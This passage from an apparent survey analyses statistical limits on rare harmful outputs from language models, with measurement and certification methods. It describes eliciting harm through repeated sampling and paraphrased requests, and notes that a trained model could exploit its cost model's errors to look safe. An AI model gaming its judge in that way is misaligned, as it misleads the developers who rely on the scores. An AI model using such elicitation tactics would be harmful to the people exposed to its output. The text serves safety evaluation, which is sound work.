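The cost model rated 55% of the reference model's answers safe, and 93% of Safe RLHF's. The table compares the RAD versions with Safe RLHF. Positive differences favour RAD, and ± marks the standard deviation across seeds. "Weighted risk" uses each version's own weights. The last two columns report GPT-4o-mini's judgments of which of two answers was less harmful. The prompts for these came from HarmBench, a collection of adversarial requests not used in training.

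| RAD weights | Safe answers | Difference in average | Difference in weighted risk | HarmBench, won | HarmBench, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 92% ± 5 | +7.9 ± 11.2 | +7.9 ± 11.2 | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Quantile, α = 10% | 88% ± 10 | −66.1 ± 46.7 | −3.0 ± 10.9 | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| CVaR, α = 10% | 97% ± 0 | −12.5 ± 2.8 | +56.6 ± 10.4 | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% ± 3 | −7.3 ± 7.6 | −0.5 ± 11.6 | 34.2% | 28.9% |
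| Power | 96% ± 1 | −3.5 ± 6.3 | +9.5 ± 8.7 | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% ± 1 | +8.2 ± 11.0 | +22.2 ± 10.0 | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| Wang | 96% ± 0 | +5.7 ± 5.0 | +27.9 ± 15.0 | 24.7% | 25.5% |

The CVaR version shows the expected trade-off most clearly, with a better tail and a worse average than Safe RLHF. The differences are not in ordinary cost points, and the weightings use different scales, so sizes in the weighted column can be compared only within the same scale. The paper also compares each model with the reference model. Combining those figures shows that Safe RLHF achieved about 60% of the CVaR version's improvement in the worst 10%, while the CVaR version achieved about 92% of Safe RLHF's improvement in the average. On these numbers, the CVaR version gave up little average improvement for its better tail, though it also scored lower than Safe RLHF on helpfulness.

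Chittepu and colleagues say that RAD models consistently give safe answers more often than the baselines, but two of the seven don't. The version that limits the mean matched Safe RLHF to within the variation between seeds, and the quantile version averaged five points lower and varied widely from seed to seed. The quantile version is also a poor test of limiting a quantile, because the researchers made training possible by spreading its weight in a bell curve around the 90th percentile, with a bandwidth of 0.1. If that is the curve's standard deviation, nearly 60% of the weight falls outside the worst 10% of outputs.

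RAD and Safe RLHF also use different reinforcement learning algorithms. RAD has no critic, a separate network that predicts future reward, and ran on two graphics processors instead of four. The equal-weights version of RAD has the same nominal target as Safe RLHF and produced about the same results, so the algorithm is a less likely explanation for the CVaR version's better tail. However, the equal-weights result has an uncertainty of 11 points, so the algorithm may still have contributed.

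A larger concern is that RAD and Safe RLHF trained against the same cost model that scored their answers for safety, average cost and weighted risk, so a model that had learned to exploit the cost model's errors would look safe. On HarmBench, which uses an independent judge, the CVaR version's lead of 28.6% to 24.9% is smaller than the variation between seeds, which is about seven points for each figure. The power and exponential versions had clearer leads. They put more weight on bad outputs without ignoring the rest, which may generalise better, but three seeds are too few to tell. HarmBench also records only which answer is less harmful, so it can't show whether the worst answers became less severe.

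*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) addresses the problem of the judge by limiting risk as measured by people's ratings instead of a machine's scores. It counts a declined request as zero harm, so a model can meet any limit by declining often enough.

### Targets at chosen quantiles

RAD's weights determine which improvements count, but a developer can't use them to request a particular improvement at a particular level. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces Quantile-Guided Alignment, which lets users specify the improvement they want at one or more quantiles, for several reward scores at once if needed. A coding assistant might have one set of targets for security and another for correctness. The method enforces these targets by adding terms to the ordinary RLHF reward.

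Wang and colleagues tested the method on conversation, where the rare failures of concern are harmful exchanges, and on code generation, where they are insecure programs. They report significantly better quality in the targeted tails, with overall performance maintained. Similarly, the CVaR version of RAD greatly improved the tail while slightly worsening the average.

A target for a single quantile is a chance constraint in another form, since VaR_α(H) ≤ τ means exactly that P(H > τ) ≤ α. Several targets together can limit much more of the distribution. Suppose a developer requires that

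- at most 10% of outputs score above 10,
- at most 1% score above 50, and
- at most 0.1% score above 90.

If the maximum score is 100, these limits also keep the mean at or below 14.4 and the CVaR of the worst 1% at or below 91. Models A, C and E from the earlier table pass, while B and D fail because they score 100 on about 1% of outputs. All five satisfied the single chance constraint at τ = 50 and α = 1%.

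Fixed targets like these don't depend on how good the reference model is. Unlike full dominance, they allow a little more rudeness in exchange for fewer serious failures. But someone has to choose the levels, and the worst 0.1% can be as severe as the scale allows, so model E passes.

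## What each limit guarantees about rare severe outputs

A limit on harm protects against rare severe outputs if it caps P(H ≥ t), the probability that an output scores t or more, for some severe score t. Limits on the mean, the violation rate and CVaR all do this, but the caps differ greatly. The proofs need a lowest possible score, so we first assume that H ranges from 0 to a maximum M.

### The ceiling that each limit sets

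If a share p of outputs score at least t, those outputs alone contribute at least p · t to the mean. A mean of at most μ therefore implies

P(H ≥ t) ≤ μ/t,

which is Markov's inequality. The same reasoning limits CVaR. The worst share α of outputs contributes α · CVaR_α(H) to the mean, and the other outputs can't pull the mean down because none of them scores below zero. CVaR_α(H) is therefore at most μ/α.

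For a tail-risk constraint, CVaR_α(H) ≤ c, take any t above c. Outputs that score at least t must make up less than a share α, because otherwise they would fill the whole tail and its average would be at least t. They all lie inside the tail, then, and contribute at least t · P(H ≥ t) to a total of at most αc. Dividing by t gives

P(H ≥ t) ≤ αc/t for t > c.

Lower scores have no ceiling, since a model that always scores exactly c meets the limit.

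A chance constraint, P(H > τ) ≤ α, limits the probability of a harm score above τ to at most α. It sets no tighter limit for more severe scores, so every output that scores above τ could have the maximum score.

| Limit | Highest possible mean | Ceiling on P(H ≥ t) | Highest possible CVaR_α |
|---|---|---|---|
| E[H] ≤ μ | μ | μ/t | μ/α, or M if lower |
| P(H > τ) ≤ α | (1 − α)τ + αM | α, for t > τ | M |
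| CVaR_α(H) ≤ c | c | αc/t, for t > c | c |

None of these bounds can be improved without further assumptions, because for each one some distribution of scores reaches it.

For any harm level above c, a CVaR limit of c and a mean limit of αc set the same ceiling on the probability of outputs at least that harmful. The mean limit is much stricter, because any model that meets it also meets the CVaR limit, but the reverse isn't true. With α = 1% and c = 10, the matching mean limit is 0.1. Model A from the earlier table, which is merely rude, has a CVaR of 10 and a mean of 1, so it passes the CVaR limit and fails the mean limit. The CVaR limit therefore gives a developer more room for mild harm without weakening the guarantee about severe harm.

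### How small the tail has to be

With α = 1% and c = 10, at most 0.01 · 10/100 = 0.1% of outputs can score 100, the worst possible score. A service that gives a million answers a day could return 1,000 such outputs every day and still meet the limit.

To permit only one output in a million to score 100 with the same c, the developer has to shrink α to 0.001%. The worst ten of a million outputs can then average at most 10, so one may score 100 if the other nine score 0. The smallest α that Liu and colleagues trained with was 10%, a tail ten thousand times as wide. The developer could instead keep α at 1% and lower c to 0.01, but then a rude remark that scores 10 could appear only once in 100,000 outputs.

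| Limit | Outputs per million that may score 100 | Score that every output may have |
|---|---|---|
| Mean at most 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| CVaR of worst 10% at most 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| CVaR of worst 1% at most 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| CVaR of worst 0.001% at most 10 | 1 | 10 |
| At most 1% above 50 | 10,000 | 50 |
| At most 0.0001% above 50 | 1 | 50 |

The chance constraint in the last row is the most direct way to set a one-in-a-million limit, but a model whose every answer scores 50 would satisfy it. The CVaR limits restrict ordinary answers more, and their ceiling on probability falls as severity rises. At α = 1% and c = 10, the ceiling is 0.5% for a score of 20, 0.2% for 50 and 0.1% for 100.

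### What an average says about reliability

If harm scores are never negative, a limit on their mean also limits how often high scores occur. For example, a mean of at most 0.0001 guarantees that no more than one output in a million scores 100. Chittepu and colleagues are therefore wrong, for such scores, to write that limits on expected cost provide "no guarantees on worst-case or tail outcomes".

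In Entesari and Fazlyab's counterexample, a share α of outputs is just above τ and the rest are at zero. This works only if ατ is smaller than μ, the limit on the mean. If μ is 0.5 and τ is 50, the construction can produce any violation rate below 1%, while Markov's inequality rules out every rate above 1%. Limiting the mean to 0.5 therefore guarantees a violation rate of at most 1%, but no tighter bound. A developer who wants a lower violation rate can get it by lowering μ.

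A fairer complaint is that the guarantee requires giving up too much helpfulness. A mean limit of 0.0001 would restrict rude remarks as tightly as the CVaR limit of 0.01 above, and few developers would accept that loss. If they relax the limit to 1 to allow ordinary rudeness, up to 1% of outputs may be the worst possible.

### Scores that can fall below zero

The critics are much closer to the truth about signed scores, such as those from the cost models that most safety training uses. If H can fall as low as −C, then H + C is never negative, and Markov's inequality applies to it:

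P(H ≥ t) ≤ (μ + C)/(t + C).

Du and colleagues assume that costs lie between −C and C, and they limit the mean to zero. They describe this limit as a relaxation of the rule that no output may cost more than zero. At t = C, the bound is C/(2C), or one half. A model could meet the limit while giving the most harmful possible answer half the time, if it gave the safest possible answer the other half.

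Real models don't come close to this worst case, but the guarantee is of little use. The Llama model that Peng and colleagues trained with Safe RLHF had a mean cost of −6.92. If the cost model's lowest possible score were −20, the inequality would guarantee only that at most 65% of answers have a cost above zero. The actual share was 23%. If the score has no lower bound, a limit on the mean guarantees nothing about the share of answers above any given threshold.

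CVaR is far less sensitive to the floor. The same shift gives

P(H ≥ t) ≤ α(c + C)/(t + C) for t > c,

which always stays below α. Set both limits, μ and c, to zero, with α = 1% and t = 10. Lowering the floor from −10 to −90 raises the ceiling from 50% to 90% under the mean limit, and from 0.5% to 0.9% under the CVaR limit. The chance constraint ignores the floor altogether. Clipping negative scores to zero, as Peng and colleagues do, also solves the problem, because a limit on the mean of the clipped scores restores the original ceiling of μ/t.

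### Yes/no scores

With yes/no labels, all three limits cap the share of harmful outputs. A developer who wants at most one harmful output in 1,000 can limit the mean to 0.001, the violation rate to 0.1%, or the CVaR of the worst 1% to 0.1. The same models pass all three, so developers using these labels don't need to debate which statistic to use.

CVaR has a practical disadvantage here. It equals min(1, p/α), so it stays at 1 once p reaches α and harmful outputs fill the tail. At α = 1%, a model that is harmful 2% of the time has the same CVaR as one that is harmful half the time. The Rockafellar–Uryasev threshold η is then 1, no output exceeds it, and the safety term provides no training signal. A developer would have to start with a wide tail and narrow it.

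### CVaR as a cautious chance constraint

Nemirovski and Shapiro use CVaR for a different purpose, as a substitute for a chance constraint that is too hard to handle directly. The result follows from applying Markov's inequality to the excess over some η below τ. Every output above τ exceeds η by more than τ − η, so

P(H > τ) ≤ E[(H − η)₊]/(τ − η).

If the right-hand side is at most α, the chance constraint holds. Rearranging that condition gives

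η + E[(H − η)₊]/α ≤ τ.

The left-hand side is the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression, whose minimum over η is CVaR_α(H). Choosing the η that minimizes it turns the condition into CVaR_α(H) ≤ τ, and every model that satisfies this also satisfies P(H > τ) ≤ α. When η = 0 and scores are never negative, the condition reduces to the one from Markov's inequality, E[H] ≤ ατ. The Stanford lecture slides *Chance Constrained Optimization* also present the CVaR condition as a Markov bound with an adjustable scale.

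The converse fails. Model D from the earlier table meets a chance constraint at τ = 50 and α = 1%, but its CVaR is 90.

Nemirovski and Shapiro call the CVaR condition a convex conservative approximation, and credit the idea to Rockafellar and Uryasev. It is conservative because it never allows anything that the chance constraint would rule out. It is convex if each score is a convex function of the quantities that the planner controls. Convexity avoids the gaps between permitted solutions that make chance constraints hard to optimise. CVaR corresponds to the ramp, the tightest of their convex bounds, so it rules out fewer good plans than their other bounds.

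Generative models lose most of the benefit of convexity because harm scores aren't convex functions of a neural network's weights. If we choose the output probabilities directly instead, the chance constraint is already linear in them, while combining two models that each meet a CVaR limit can produce one that violates it. Replacing the chance constraint with a CVaR limit would then replace an easy condition with a harder one. CVaR still provides the conservative guarantee and, for training on a fixed list of examples, a usable gradient.

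A CVaR limit is also more cautious than a direct limit on the probability of exceeding τ. *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) gives formulas that can be used to calculate the difference. Its "buffered probability of exceedance" is the share of worst outcomes that average exactly τ. The condition CVaR_α(H) ≤ τ keeps this share at or below α, and the true violation rate, P(H > τ), is lower than this share. For an exponential tail it is lower by a factor of e, about 2.7. For a Pareto tail, in which P(H > h) falls in proportion to h⁻ᵃ, the factor is (a/(a − 1))ᵃ, which is 4 at a = 2 and grows as the tail gets heavier. The table assumes a developer who wants at most 1% of outputs above 50 and enforces this by holding the CVaR of the worst 1% at exactly 50.

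| Tail of the harm score | Share of outputs above 50 | Score that 1% of outputs exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.37% | 41 |
| Pareto, a = 3 | 0.30% | 33 |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 0.25% | 25 |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 0.19% | 17 |

Harm scores usually have a maximum, so these shapes can describe only part of the scale. If every violation scored 100 and everything else scored 0, the CVaR condition would lower the permitted rate of violations to 0.5%.

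Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, measure the caution of a CVaR limit by the extra cost to a planner. For light tails, the relative extra cost vanishes as α shrinks. With an exponential tail, CVaR exceeds value at risk by one mean, which adds 22% at α = 1% and 7% at one in a million, even though the violation rate is too low by a factor of 2.7 at every α. For heavy tails, the extra cost settles at a constant factor. In their example of supplying distribution centres, the quantities in the CVaR plan were about 1.12 times those in the chance-constrained plan for light-tailed demand and 1.93 times for heavy-tailed demand.

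Scaling the CVaR plan back until the chance constraint only just holds can recover most of the loss. A model developer could do something similar by training at several CVaR limits above τ and keeping the loosest one for which the counted violation rate is still below α. This seems worth trying, since *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) also notes that CVaR approximations are often too conservative in practice. Under its assumptions, the method in *ALSO-X and ALSO-X+* (2020) always does at least as well as the CVaR approximation, but it may be slower because it solves many similar problems in a binary search.

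### One dangerous prompt

All these ceilings hold for a particular distribution of prompts, and a model can meet a pooled limit even if one prompt is extremely dangerous. Suppose users send 1,000 different prompts equally often. One prompt produces an answer that scores 100 half the time, and every other answer scores 0. Severe answers make up 0.05% of all outputs, or a twentieth of the worst 1%, so the pooled CVaR is 5. The model passes a limit of 10, and it would still pass if that prompt produced the worst possible answer every time.

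A separate limit for each prompt exposes the problem, because the dangerous prompt's own CVaR is 100. If CVaR_α(H) ≤ c for every prompt, the ceiling αc/t also holds for every prompt, regardless of how often users send it.

Averaging the per-prompt CVaRs gives only 0.1 in this example. In general, a limit of c on the averaged CVaR guarantees only that

P(H ≥ t) ≤ c/t.

This bound doesn't depend on the tail fraction α. Each prompt's mean is at most its CVaR, so the overall mean is at most c, and the bound follows from Markov's inequality. It can't be tightened, because if 10% of prompts always get answers that score 100 and the rest always get answers that score 0, the averaged CVaR is 10 at every α up to 100%. With α = 1%, a limit of 10 on the averaged CVaR allows up to 100,000 severe outputs in a million, while the same limit on the pooled CVaR allows up to 1,000. This difference remains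 with yes/no scores, because the averaged CVaR still depends on how the harmful answers are spread over prompts.

A pooled CVaR limit protects any group that makes up at least a share α of all outputs, because the group's average score can't exceed the average of the worst share α. For example, if at least 1% of a service's questions are about medicine, a limit of 10 at α = 1% guarantees that the answers to them have a mean harm of at most 10. If fewer than 1% are about medicine, the mean harm of those answers can exceed 10.

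### Users who choose their prompts and try again

A hostile user in the 1,000-prompt example would send the dangerous prompt every time and get a severe answer on half the attempts. The pooled limit would still hold for the original mix of prompts, but this user's prompts don't come from that mix. Once the prompt circulates online, other users send it too, and the overall mix changes.

One response is to require the limit for every distribution within some distance of the original. This requirement quickly becomes hard to meet. For the violation rate to stay at or below 1% under every distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original is at most 0.1, the rate under the original can be at most about 1.7 in ten million, because a shift of that size can turn prompts that occur once in six million requests into 1% of the traffic. Robustness was also expensive in Deo and Murthy's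 supply example. With a radius of 0.1 and a 95% reliability target, the robust plan cost 33% more than the ordinary one for a light tail and 235% more for a heavy tail. At a target of 99.2%, it cost 120% and 9,067% more, respectively.

A limit for each prompt would still hold if the mix of prompts changed, but developers can test only a limited list of prompts, and an attacker can write one that isn't on it. Even for a prompt on the list, repeated attempts can produce a severe answer. With α = 1%, c = 10 and t = 100, the limit allows each answer up to a 0.1% chance of being severe. At that ceiling, if attempts are independent, a user who sends the same prompt 693 times has a 50% chance of getting at least one severe answer, rising to 63% after 1,000 attempts. This is how Angell and colleagues could get Llama-3.1-8B to answer a much larger share of requests harmfully when they tried each one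 10,000 times. To keep the chance below 1% over 1,000 attempts, a developer needs a ceiling of one in 100,000 per answer, which means α = 0.01% with the same c.

*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) filters out candidate answers that look too toxic and adjusts the filter's threshold from round to round to control the CVaR of the toxicity that users receive. The tests include a simulated adversary that gradually selects more toxic responses. If the filter removes every candidate, the system returns nothing and the round counts as zero toxicity. The reported results exclude the first 100 rounds, during which the filter settles. Such a filter can limit tail toxicity over a long run, but the first user to find a new dangerous prompt may get an answer before the filter adapts.

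The ceilings also limit severe outputs only when the scorer rates them as severe. Suppose a limit guarantees that at most one output in a million scores 100, but the scorer rates some severe outputs as harmless, and these make up 100 in every million outputs. The true rate of severe outputs can then be 101 in a million, and tightening the limit could remove at most one of those 101.

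## Measuring and certifying very rare outputs

A limit on rare severe outputs is useful only to the extent that someone can check it. The expected constraint seems easier to check than a one-in-a-million limit, but it loses most of this advantage when the two offer the same protection. It seems easier because every output in a sample helps to estimate the mean, while a sample of ordinary size may contain none of the outputs that a one-in-a-million limit concerns.

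### How many clean samples are enough

Suppose a tester draws n prompts independently, samples one output for each, and finds none that scores above τ. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, every rate for which this chance is below 5%. That leaves

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Showing that at most one output in a million exceeds τ takes about three million clean samples. A single violation raises the number of samples needed to 4.7 million, and two raise it to 6.3 million. To pass reliably, a model needs a true rate well below the limit. If its rate is exactly one in a million, it has only a 5% chance of producing three million clean outputs. At one in ten million, the chance is 74%.

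The same sample also bounds the mean and CVaR if the score has a maximum. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and all n sampled outputs score 0. Then at most a fraction 3/n of the model's outputs can score above 0, and in the worst case they all score 100. The mean is therefore at most 300/n, and CVaR is at most 300/(αn).

| Limit | Clean samples needed | Outputs per million that may score 100 |
|---|---|---|
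| At most 1% above 50 | 300 | 10,000 |
| Mean at most 0.1 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| CVaR of worst 1% at most 10 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Mean at most 0.0001 | 3 million | 1 |
| CVaR of worst 0.001% at most 10 | 3 million | 1 |
| At most 0.0001% above 50 | 3 million | 1 |

The number of samples depends on how rare the severe outputs must be, and hardly at all on which statistic the developer limits. A mean is cheap to check only when the limit on it is loose. (Real samples include some mild scores, which raise the numbers for the mean and CVaR but not for the violation rate.)

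These figures depend on the score having a maximum of 100, but a score that measures damage may have no maximum. An output that occurs once in ten million samples and does a billion points of damage adds 100 to the mean, and three million samples have a 74% chance of missing it. Without some assumption about the tail, no number of samples can put an upper bound on the mean or on CVaR. The bound on the violation rate still holds because it doesn't depend on severity. Value at risk (VaR) can also be bounded for any distribution, since the highest of 299 scores is at or above VaR at α = 1% with 95% confidence.

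Assuming a shape for the tail can still leave CVaR very uncertain. For the Pareto tails described earlier, CVaR is a/(a − 1) times the value at risk. A tester who estimates a = 1.2 from 100 tail outputs has a standard error of about 0.12, and values of a within one standard error give ratios from about 4 to 13.5. The sample mean also converges slowly. At a = 1.5, making it ten times as precise takes about a thousand times as many samples, instead of the usual hundred. The number of samples needed to certify a mean also weakens the defence of the expected constraint that relies on rescaling H. If a disaster scores 100,000 instead of 100, certifying the same limit on the mean takes a thousand times as many clean samples.

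### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues ran the repeated-sampling test described earlier on five models, at T = 1 and without jailbreaks. The table shows the share of the 313 requests that received at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Greedy decoding | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
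| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Which model ranks as safer can depend on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B looks at least as safe as Qwen2.5-7B in small tests but less safe after about 1,000 samples per request.

This kind of figure is sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The judge seems to err less often than that, at least on Olmo's refusals, because Olmo's figure was only 17.9%. But we can't tell from the experiment how much of the other models' figures comes from false alarms.

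Each model gave 3.13 million answers, slightly more than the number needed for a one-in-a-million limit. Even if none had been harmful, they wouldn't have certified that limit for prompts in general, because they covered only 313 different prompts. If one prompt in a thousand always drew a harmful answer, a random set of 313 would contain no such prompt 73% of the time. Repeated sampling measures the rate of harmful answers to a particular prompt, so bounding the rate across all prompts at one in a million takes about three million independently drawn prompts.

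### Importance sampling

Direct sampling spends nearly all its effort on harmless answers. Importance sampling draws from a second model, q, that gives harmful answers more often, and then corrects for the difference. Let h(y) be 1 if answer y is harmful and 0 otherwise. For a fixed prompt x,

P(harmful) = Σ_y π(y | x) · h(y) = Σ_y q(y | x) · [π(y | x)/q(y | x)] · h(y).

The tester samples answers from q, gives each harmful answer the weight π/q and each harmless one zero, and averages the weights. This average is an unbiased estimate of the probability that π produces a harmful answer, as long as q can produce every harmful answer that π can.

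Suppose π gives a harmful answer to a prompt once in 10,000 times, and each harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely under q. About 50 of 500 samples from q will be harmful, each with weight 1/1,000, so the estimate will be close to 0.0001, with a typical error of 13%. Sampling directly from π would take about 550,000 answers to reach the same accuracy.

In practice, the method saves fewer samples because the answers' weights vary, and a few heavily weighted answers can dominate the average. Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from 10,000 direct samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for measuring flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest. It requires access to the model's parameters, which outside testers often lack.

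The comparison with direct sampling can't confirm the smallest estimates. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate from 0.05% to 0.18%, and Angell and colleagues left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answer. One of their estimates is 5 × 10⁻¹², which would take hundreds of billions of samples to check directly.

Importance sampling can also miss a whole type of harm. If q rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that π does produce, most samples won't contain it, so the estimate will usually be too low and nothing in the sample will show the error. A guarantee would require every harmful answer to be at least K times as likely under q as under π. Then n clean samples from q would show that π's rate is at most 3/(Kn). But this condition has to hold even for harmful answers that nobody has seen. The clean-sample rule therefore remains the way to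 get a certificate, although it needs far more samples than importance sampling needs for a good estimate.

### One request, many wordings

Because the estimates take little compute, Angell and colleagues could measure how much the wording of a request matters. They had another language model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to get past the safety training. The estimated violation rate often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording to 0.15% with the worst paraphrase. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in eight million to 28%.

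These are the highest of 25 estimates, so chance may have inflated some of them, but direct sampling supports the general pattern. The researchers sampled 100 answers per request on a subset of 100 requests. When they switched to the worst paraphrase, the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

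A limit for each prompt is hard to certify even when a developer can draw millions of samples. The result applies only to the exact wording tested, and a user who phrases the same request slightly differently may get the harmful output thousands of times as often.

### Forecasting from a small test

If developers can't test as many prompts as users will send, they can try to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues measured the probability that each test query draws a particular harmful output, and predicted the highest such probability in a much larger set of queries. They used extreme-value theory, which describes the highest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution, and the researchers assumed the Gumbel type.

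They first converted each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. In a Gumbel-type tail, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ is close to a straight line:

log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b, with a < 0.

The researchers fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst of n queries, they looked for the score that a share 1/n of queries exceeds. Setting the left-hand side to log(1/n) gives

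ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a.

In terms of probabilities, this means that −log p for the worst query shrinks as a power of n, the number of queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has p = 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁶. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and it should fall by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in n. The forecast for the worst query's p is then about 3 × 10⁻⁵ for 10,000 queries, 4 × 10⁻⁴ for 100,000 and 0.3% for a million. A test that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no harmful outputs.

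The main tests covered requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The Gumbel method had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries instead of only the worst, had an average error of 2.4 orders. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

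Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the Gumbel forecasts were within one order of magnitude. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 on average.

Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated without sampling. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer that contained a telltale keyword and estimated each probability from 100 to 500 sampled answers. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

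Forecasting also reveals risk that no single query shows. If n queries have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

which can approach one even when every pᵢ is small. With 1,000 test queries, forecasts of this quantity were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method.

All these forecasts assume that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the ten highest scores already lie in the part of the tail where the straight line holds. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation over at most about three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires six. They give no uncertainty intervals, and a line fitted to ten noisy points can be far off when extended that far.

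Angell and colleagues made a related forecast without assuming a Gumbel tail. They used 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to estimate the share of queries with a violation rate above a given level, then used that share to estimate the chance that many new queries would include at least one above that level. The forecasts agreed well with the other 70%. However, the random split put paraphrases of the same request in both groups, so this test was easier than predicting the risk of new kinds of request.

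### Sampling the far tail of a score

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate how often a yes/no event occurs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) estimates the whole distribution of a graded score, including its far tail. One could use such a distribution to calculate the violation rate at any threshold and CVaR at any α.

They sampled from reweighted versions of the model, with each output's probability proportional to π(y | x) · exp(kH). This is the imagined adversary's distribution from the discussion of entropic risk. Nobody can sample from it directly, so the method starts with one output, cuts it at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that makes the outputs follow the reweighted distribution in the long run. Increasing k in stages moves the outputs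 further into the tail. A final step combines all the stages and corrects for the reweighting.

The test used TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and measured how difficult the text was to read instead of how harmful it was. Both the new method and direct sampling generated about 400 million tokens. Direct sampling produced 4.2 million stories and found few or none in the tail, while the new method estimated probability densities several orders of magnitude lower. Doubling the number of steps changed some of those estimates by nearly their full value, and Dorman and colleagues conclude that the estimates are rough but probably of the right order of magnitude.

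The method needs access only to the model's outputs, so outside testers could use it through an ordinary interface that lets them continue a partial answer. It also needs a score that rises gradually, because a label that is 0 for almost every output cannot guide the search. Dorman and colleagues suggest replacing such a label with a smoother score that correlates with it. This is one practical reason to prefer graded harm scores to yes/no labels.

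Many of the "hardest to read" stories they found were nonsense in which the model repeated one syllable dozens of times. The readability formula rates such text as difficult because it contains very long words. Answers whose harm a judge overrates could fill the extreme tail of a harm score in the same way, so people would need to read a sample of that tail before relying on a CVaR limit at a tiny α.

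### Judging estimates of tiny probabilities

Choosing among estimators requires scoring their errors, and ordinary measures work badly for tiny probabilities. Squared error hardly distinguishes an estimate of 10⁻⁹ from one of 10⁻⁶. Error on a logarithmic scale does, but it is infinite when an estimator returns exactly zero, as some often do.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a family of penalties that stay finite at zero. If the true probability is p and the estimate is p̂, the penalty is

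∫ (t − p)/(t + ε)ˢ dt, taken from p to p̂,

where ε is a tiny constant and s sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Ignoring ε, an estimate ten times too low and one ten times too high get the same penalty at s = 1.5. At s = 2, the low estimate gets 4.8 times the penalty of the high one, and for hundredfold errors the ratio is 26.

The researchers compared methods for estimating how often a random input makes a given token the model's top prediction, using transformers with one, two and four layers. The reference probabilities, measured on about 4.3 billion inputs, ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. Those at the low end are noisy, because an event with probability 10⁻⁹ would occur only about four times in that many inputs. Two methods that search for suitable inputs often found none and returned zero. Another, quadratic logit decomposition, never returned zero but tended to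 overestimate.

Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For example, an event with probability 10⁻⁹ can become nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten given that the previous step has happened. At s = 1.5, this method did best on two of the three models and about tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the third. At s = 2, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate.

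A developer deciding whether to release a model has reason to use the second setting, since underestimating the risk of a catastrophe does more harm than a false alarm. But an estimator that usually overestimates doesn't provide an upper bound, and its estimate may still be too low for the event that matters.

### Choosing a filter with a guarantee

Certificates usually apply to a filter placed after the model, because a filter has few settings to test. A guard model scores each answer, and the system withholds any that score above a cutoff. The developer has n calibration examples with trusted harm scores and wants the loosest filter that still meets a limit on harm. If a refusal counts as zero harm, tightening the filter never increases the harm on any example.

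Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a simple rule for this case. Let L̄ be the average loss on the calibration examples at a given cutoff, and let B be the maximum possible loss. The developer picks the loosest cutoff for which

(n · L̄ + B)/(n + 1) ≤ μ.

The expected loss on the next example is then at most μ. The proof treats the next example as if it had the worst possible loss, B. It assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the n + 1 examples is equally likely, so the next one is no more likely than any other to have a high loss. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

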